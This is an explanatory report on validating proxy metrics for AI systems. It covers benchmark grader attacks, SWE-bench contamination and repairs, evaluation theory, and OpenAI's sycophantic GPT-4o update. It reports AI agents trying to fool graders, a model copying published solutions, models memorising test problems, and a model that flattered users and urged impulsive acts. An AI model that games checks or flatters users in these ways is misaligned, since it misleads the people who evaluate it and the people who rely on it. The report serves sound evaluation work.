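There is good evidence that a careful team can make cheating much harder. Repairs worked on the four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, and the defences in SWE-Marathon stopped every bypass that its audit detected. Rajan gave an AI agent up to an hour per task to fool the graders of 61 scientific tasks, and the agent failed on all of them.

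But a team can repair only the weaknesses it knows about. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or removing 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong solution. The jump from 22.4% to 57.8% with a newer attacker also suggests that checks that stop today's models may not stop the next ones.

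Repairing the grader also can't make up for tasks missing from the evaluation. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), consider an evaluator who publishes a fixed set of tasks and a developer who chooses the model that scores highest on them. Even if nobody cheats and no test questions leak into the training data, the developer has a reason to concentrate on the kinds of task in the set and neglect the rest. The paper proves that if the set leaves out any task that matters to society, high scores on it can't guarantee that the developer's choice is the best one for society. Like Theorem 1, this result rules out a guarantee but doesn't mean there will be a loss in every case. The proof uses a case where the missing task is very important and favours a different model.

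Truong and colleagues suggest keeping the tasks private and drawing some at random for each evaluation. A developer who can't predict the draw does best to improve on everything that might come up. But published results gradually reveal what the evaluator tends to test. If there are N possible tasks and the evaluator reveals k of them in each of t rounds, the loss to society is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N),

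where B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a task. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula gives no protection once kt is more than a third of N. With 400 possible tasks and 20 revealed per round, that happens in the seventh round. The remedy in the paper is to keep adding the kinds of task that users' complaints show to be missing. In a simulation based on real benchmark data, the loss kept growing without such additions, but with them it rose at first and then fell. The simulation doesn't show how real developers behave.

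OWE-Bench measures something similar in AI agents. Cole and colleagues gave agents practice cases for each task, then used the same rule to score the finished work on those cases and on hidden ones. On the 21 tasks where they could compare the two, scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases. Cheating can't explain this gap, since they found attempted cheating in only 1.3% of runs. Part of the gap is deliberate, because some hidden cases test conditions that the practice cases lack. Without the two tasks that differed most in this way, the gap was 12 points. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every practice check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

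The practice scores still put the 14 models in nearly the right order. The clear exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points lower on the hidden cases and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if only the practice cases had counted. The practice scores also helped to choose between attempts by the same model. Picking the attempt with the highest practice score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice.

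## Deciding what the proxy may be used for and watching it in use

Before relying on any proxy, a team should decide what it will use the score for and check whether its evidence supports that use. For example, the practice scores in OWE-Bench ranked the models well but overstated their success, so a team could use such scores to choose a model but not to tell customers how often it succeeds.

### Four uses, in order of rising pressure

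A team can use a proxy to find problems, compare versions, decide whether a version may launch, or train the system. The pressure on the proxy usually rises in that order. The table lists the proposed evidence requirements for each use, and each row also requires the evidence in the rows above it. The proposal draws on the work of METR, Gao and colleagues, Landesberg and Rajan, among others, but it is not an established standard and nobody has tested it as a whole. It sets no universal pass marks because studies of gaming use different tasks, evaluators and measures and do not support a single law, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out.

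| Use | Example | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Staff read the conversations with the lowest scores | A stated outcome, and a sample in which low-scoring cases contain more failures than randomly chosen ones |
| Comparing versions | The team keeps the prompt with the higher average score | Comparisons in which the score and the outcome moved in the same direction, and tests for bias towards length and style |
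| Gating a launch | The team releases only versions that score above 80 | The false-pass rate, the share of real successes that pass, and the score of a system that does nothing; for a new kind of change, the outcome itself |
| Training target | The system earns a reward for each high score | A best-of-n curve, an attack on the check by a model at least as capable as the one in training, and outcome measurements during the run |

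A proxy used for diagnosis can make many errors and still be useful, because a person looks at each case before anything changes. Suppose 10% of conversations go badly, and a judging model flags 70% of those and 20% of the rest. Then 28% of the flagged conversations are bad, so a reviewer who reads only those finds almost three times as many problems as by reading the same number at random.

The same judge may be useless for comparing versions. If a new version sounds more confident, the judge might flag only 50% of its bad conversations and 10% of its good ones. The flagged share would then fall from 25% for the old version to 14% for the new one, even though just as many conversations go badly.

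A proxy used for comparisons mainly needs to get the direction of a change right. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for checking proxies in A/B tests, reports that the quality of decisions depended mainly on how often the proxy and the outcome moved in the same direction, not on how strongly they correlated. The evidence is limited to two public datasets and 80 simulated experiments, but the result is plausible because choosing between two versions requires only knowing which is better.

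A gate also depends on the level of the score. If a test suite overstates every version's success rate by 20 percentage points, a version that passes 80% of the tests solves only 60% of the problems. Teams also try again when a version fails, so if each bad version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a team that submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. And an average can hide a rare failure that should block a launch by itself, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer.

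Training is the most demanding use of a proxy because the system changes in response to the score. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. A team can't fully do this before a training run because the trained system doesn't exist yet. The team therefore has to measure the outcome during the run and again before deployment, as Skalse and colleagues also advise.

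The order is typical, but there are exceptions. A program that tries a thousand prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one may put more pressure on a proxy than a gate that a team uses twice a year.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users both to train a model and to decide whether to launch it. The resulting version of GPT-4o flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

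The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added the thumbs data as a reward signal. OpenAI considers this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes it good for diagnosis. But user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

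Suppose an honest answer earns 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from user feedback, while a flattering one earns 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The two tie at about 43%, so a team that raises the weight gradually may see no problem until it passes that point.

Before launch, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions were generally favourable, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody specifically flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no launch test that tracked sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts.

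OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on all of these, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the training signal. The testers' unease was too vague to settle the decision, but OpenAI could have turned it into a measurement. For example, it could have asked the model the same factual questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion, and counted how often the opinion changed a correct answer.

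OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a quick reversal left many people with the faulty version for several days.

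OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That weighting helps only with users who eventually tire of flattery.

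OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its account includes no experiment that removes only the thumbs signal, so it does not show how much that signal contributed.

### Safeguards and what they miss

A proxy that qualifies for a use can later become unfit for it if the model, the users or the product changes. The most basic safeguard is to keep measuring the outcome on a random sample of cases. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, recommends checking both the cases that a monitor flags and those it doesn't, and linking them to expert reviews, complaints and incident reports as these arrive. A team that checks only flagged cases never learns what the monitor misses. The review also suggests prioritizing uncertain cases and those on which monitors disagree. This finds more problems, but the team should count these cases separately, or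 it will overestimate how common problems are.

A sample can mislead if some people are harder to reach. Suppose a support company phones 200 customers. Of the 100 who answer, 80 have had their problem solved. If only 50 of the 100 who didn't answer have had theirs solved, the true rate for all 200 is 65%, not 80%. *proxymate* (2026), which describes a tool used at Meta, warns that a proxy can pass every accuracy check on a labelled sample and still give biased totals if the sample doesn't represent the whole population.

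Another safeguard is a second measure that would probably get worse if somebody gamed the first. The team can find one by checking its list of ways to raise the score. If a judging model might reward padding, for instance, the team can measure how long users take to find the fact they need. This fails if both measures miss the same problem, as OpenAI's evaluations and A/B tests did. It also stops working if the team adds the second measure to the training reward, because the system then learns to raise the combined score, which is another proxy.

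Teams should also keep some test cases private and replace them regularly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers can fit a model to a benchmark by repeatedly evaluating and adjusting it, even if no test case leaks into the training data. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts, each on a different set of 200 cases, and the true pass rate is 70%. The best result will be about 76% by luck alone, and the team will need fresh cases to see that nothing has improved.

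The same applies to the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judging model's prompt until it agreed exactly with human labels on 12 of 15 cases (80%). On the full set of 54, which includes those 15, agreement was 51.9%, so the judge matched the labels on only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Part of the drop may come from the labels, because *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that a model calibrated on human judgements labelled those 39. Fresh cases don't fix a faulty check, however, because a grader that crashes on an empty file and gives it full marks will do the same on new tasks.

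Finally, a team needs to decide in advance what result will make it end a training run or restore the previous version. A support company might restore the old version if the share of solved problems is at least five percentage points below the old figure in two successive samples. Without such a stopping rule, people who have spent months on a release can easily find reasons to wait for more data.

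A stopping rule can't catch harm that appears more slowly than the team checks for it, such as code that becomes hard to maintain after a year. It can also react to noise. If a team draws a new sample every week and applies a 5% significance test each time, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. Requiring two bad results in a row makes false alarms much rarer but delays the response by a week.

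### How many passes to check

A small rise in false passes can cancel an apparent improvement. Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 63%, while the share of passes that are false rises from 5% to 10%. The share of cases that pass and are good then falls from 57% to 56.7%.

To detect such a rise, the team can check a random sample of passes from each version. The number it needs per version is approximately

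n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new shares of false passes. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For a rise from 5% to 10%,

n = 6.185 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 340.

On average, the team would then find 17 false passes in the old version's sample and 34 in the new one's. Detecting a rise to 15% would take only about 110 checks per version, but detecting a rise to 7.5% would take about 1,160. If the team knows from long experience that the old version's share is 5%, it can compare the new version with that figure and needs about 150 checks to detect a rise to 10%.

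These numbers assume that the cases are independent and the reviewers are always right. If reviewers overlook a third of the false passes, they will see a rise from 3.3% to 6.7%, and the team will need about 530 checks per version. The calculation applies to the share of passes that are false, not to the false-pass rate.

At 50 checks a week, 340 checks take seven weeks. A team that can't do more than 50 a week should expect to catch only large problems quickly, so it should roll out risky changes to a few users first.

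### A target of twice as many pull requests

Proxies also come under optimization pressure when managers make them targets for people. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

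By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025 (21.2). To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, with colleagues in the same months as a control. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the researchers are more confident about the direction of the effect than its size.

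He and colleagues then looked for signs that developers had met the target without producing more work:

- Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose when each developer began using AI, and continued to rise over the following months.
- Developers did not split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.
- The extra pull requests were not mostly routine maintenance. Those adding features rose 2.1-fold and those fixing bugs 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.
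- Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

This is good evidence that developers did not simply inflate the count. But larger pull requests can contain needless code, and the additional fixes may repair faults that AI introduced. He and colleagues say that their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

The count also didn't measure the added work for reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

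The company reversed merged changes no more often than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They claim no more than that because these measures miss many defects and reveal little about whether the code will be easy to maintain.

The researchers recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside the target for output. Coverage alone would be easy to game, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. The median reviewer was already approving roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. To find out whether the extra work was valuable, the company could randomly sample merged changes, check whether anyone uses the new features and whether the fixes still hold, and add up the hours authors and reviewers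 spent on each change.

### Tests that reject correct work and problems seen in training

A benchmark can lose its value because its tests reject correct work, or because models saw its problems in training. SWE-bench Verified, which METR's study of maintainers used, had both faults. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

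OpenAI chose 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need, such as a function name missing from the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

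The audit found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gives 59.4% as the share for the whole benchmark. Even at 16%, the faults made the benchmark unsuitable for evaluating the best models. If nobody could pass those 82 problems by skill alone, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The leading score was already 80.9%, so further improvements in coding skill could barely raise it.

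OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies to find out whether they had seen the problems. All three could reproduce exact details of some problems or their solutions. Seeing the problems beforehand can raise a model's score without making it better at coding, so it counts as gaming.

| | Tests reject correct work | Problems seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the score | It stays flat when skill improves | It rises when skill does not |
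| Weakness in the proxy | Poor connection | Gaming |
| How to detect it | Have an engineer solve the problem from the description alone | Compare scores on old problems and on new ones of similar difficulty |
| Remedy | Correct the descriptions or tests | Replace the problems |

The faults also make each other worse. One problem's tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. When a test depends on an unstated detail, a model that has memorized the original solution has an advantage over a better programmer who hasn't. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

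OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected models' exposure to it during training. The recall tests show that exposure occurred, but not how many points it added to any model's score. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to drop a benchmark that could make its rivals look better.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark uses code with restrictive licences and private code from startups to make exposure in training less likely. This seems to have helped, since OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of recall. But new problems do not guarantee good tests, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too after the best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

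OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review with AI agents found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate review by engineers found faults in 249. Some tests again rejected correct work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space while the hidden test requires two. Other tests accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

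### When to repair, restrict or retire a proxy

Repairing a proxy is worthwhile if the team knows what is wrong, can check that the repair works, and can still tell the proxy's versions apart afterwards. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how the benchmark's maintainers produced its second version, which keeps 642 of the 731 tasks. Each description had to state every behaviour that the tests check, without revealing how the original solution achieves it. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then solved the problem from the new description. The maintainers kept the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

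They also cut the agents' access to the internet. A leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks once GitHub was blocked. Replacing the tests would not have fixed this problem, because the copied solutions were correct.

Stricter tests can reject correct solutions, as Rajan's new tests did. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes another case, the SWE-ABS project, which added tests to SWE-bench Verified. The project's developers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference solution, and they had to revise or remove those tests. A team that tightens a check should therefore try it on several different correct solutions.

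A repaired proxy may still be unfit for its old use. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. The benchmark can still separate these models from weaker ones, which score as low as 87.2%. For closer comparisons, Dan and colleagues offer a harder set of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. Each of those tasks is worth about two points, however, so small differences on this set also mean little.

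If a proxy fails at one use, a team can restrict it to a less demanding use for which it works. Thumbs-down clicks can help staff find bad answers even if they are a poor training reward. Similarly, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results on 484 of its problems. A team can also drop the faulty cases. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removes 113 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro based on published audits, leaving 618. Anyone who reports such a score should name the version, because results on the sets of 731, 642 and 618 tasks are not directly comparable.

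A team should retire a proxy when changes in the score mostly reflect the proxy's faults, when every version the team cares about scores near the maximum, or when each repair leads to another way of gaming it. The same applies when maintaining the proxy costs more than measuring the outcome.

A replacement proxy needs the same scrutiny as the old one. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February after testing it for exposure, but published its detailed audit of the tasks only when it withdrew the recommendation in July. A team should audit the new measure before adopting it and score the same few versions of the product with both measures. Otherwise, if the score jumps in the month of the change, nobody will know whether the product improved or the new measure is easier.
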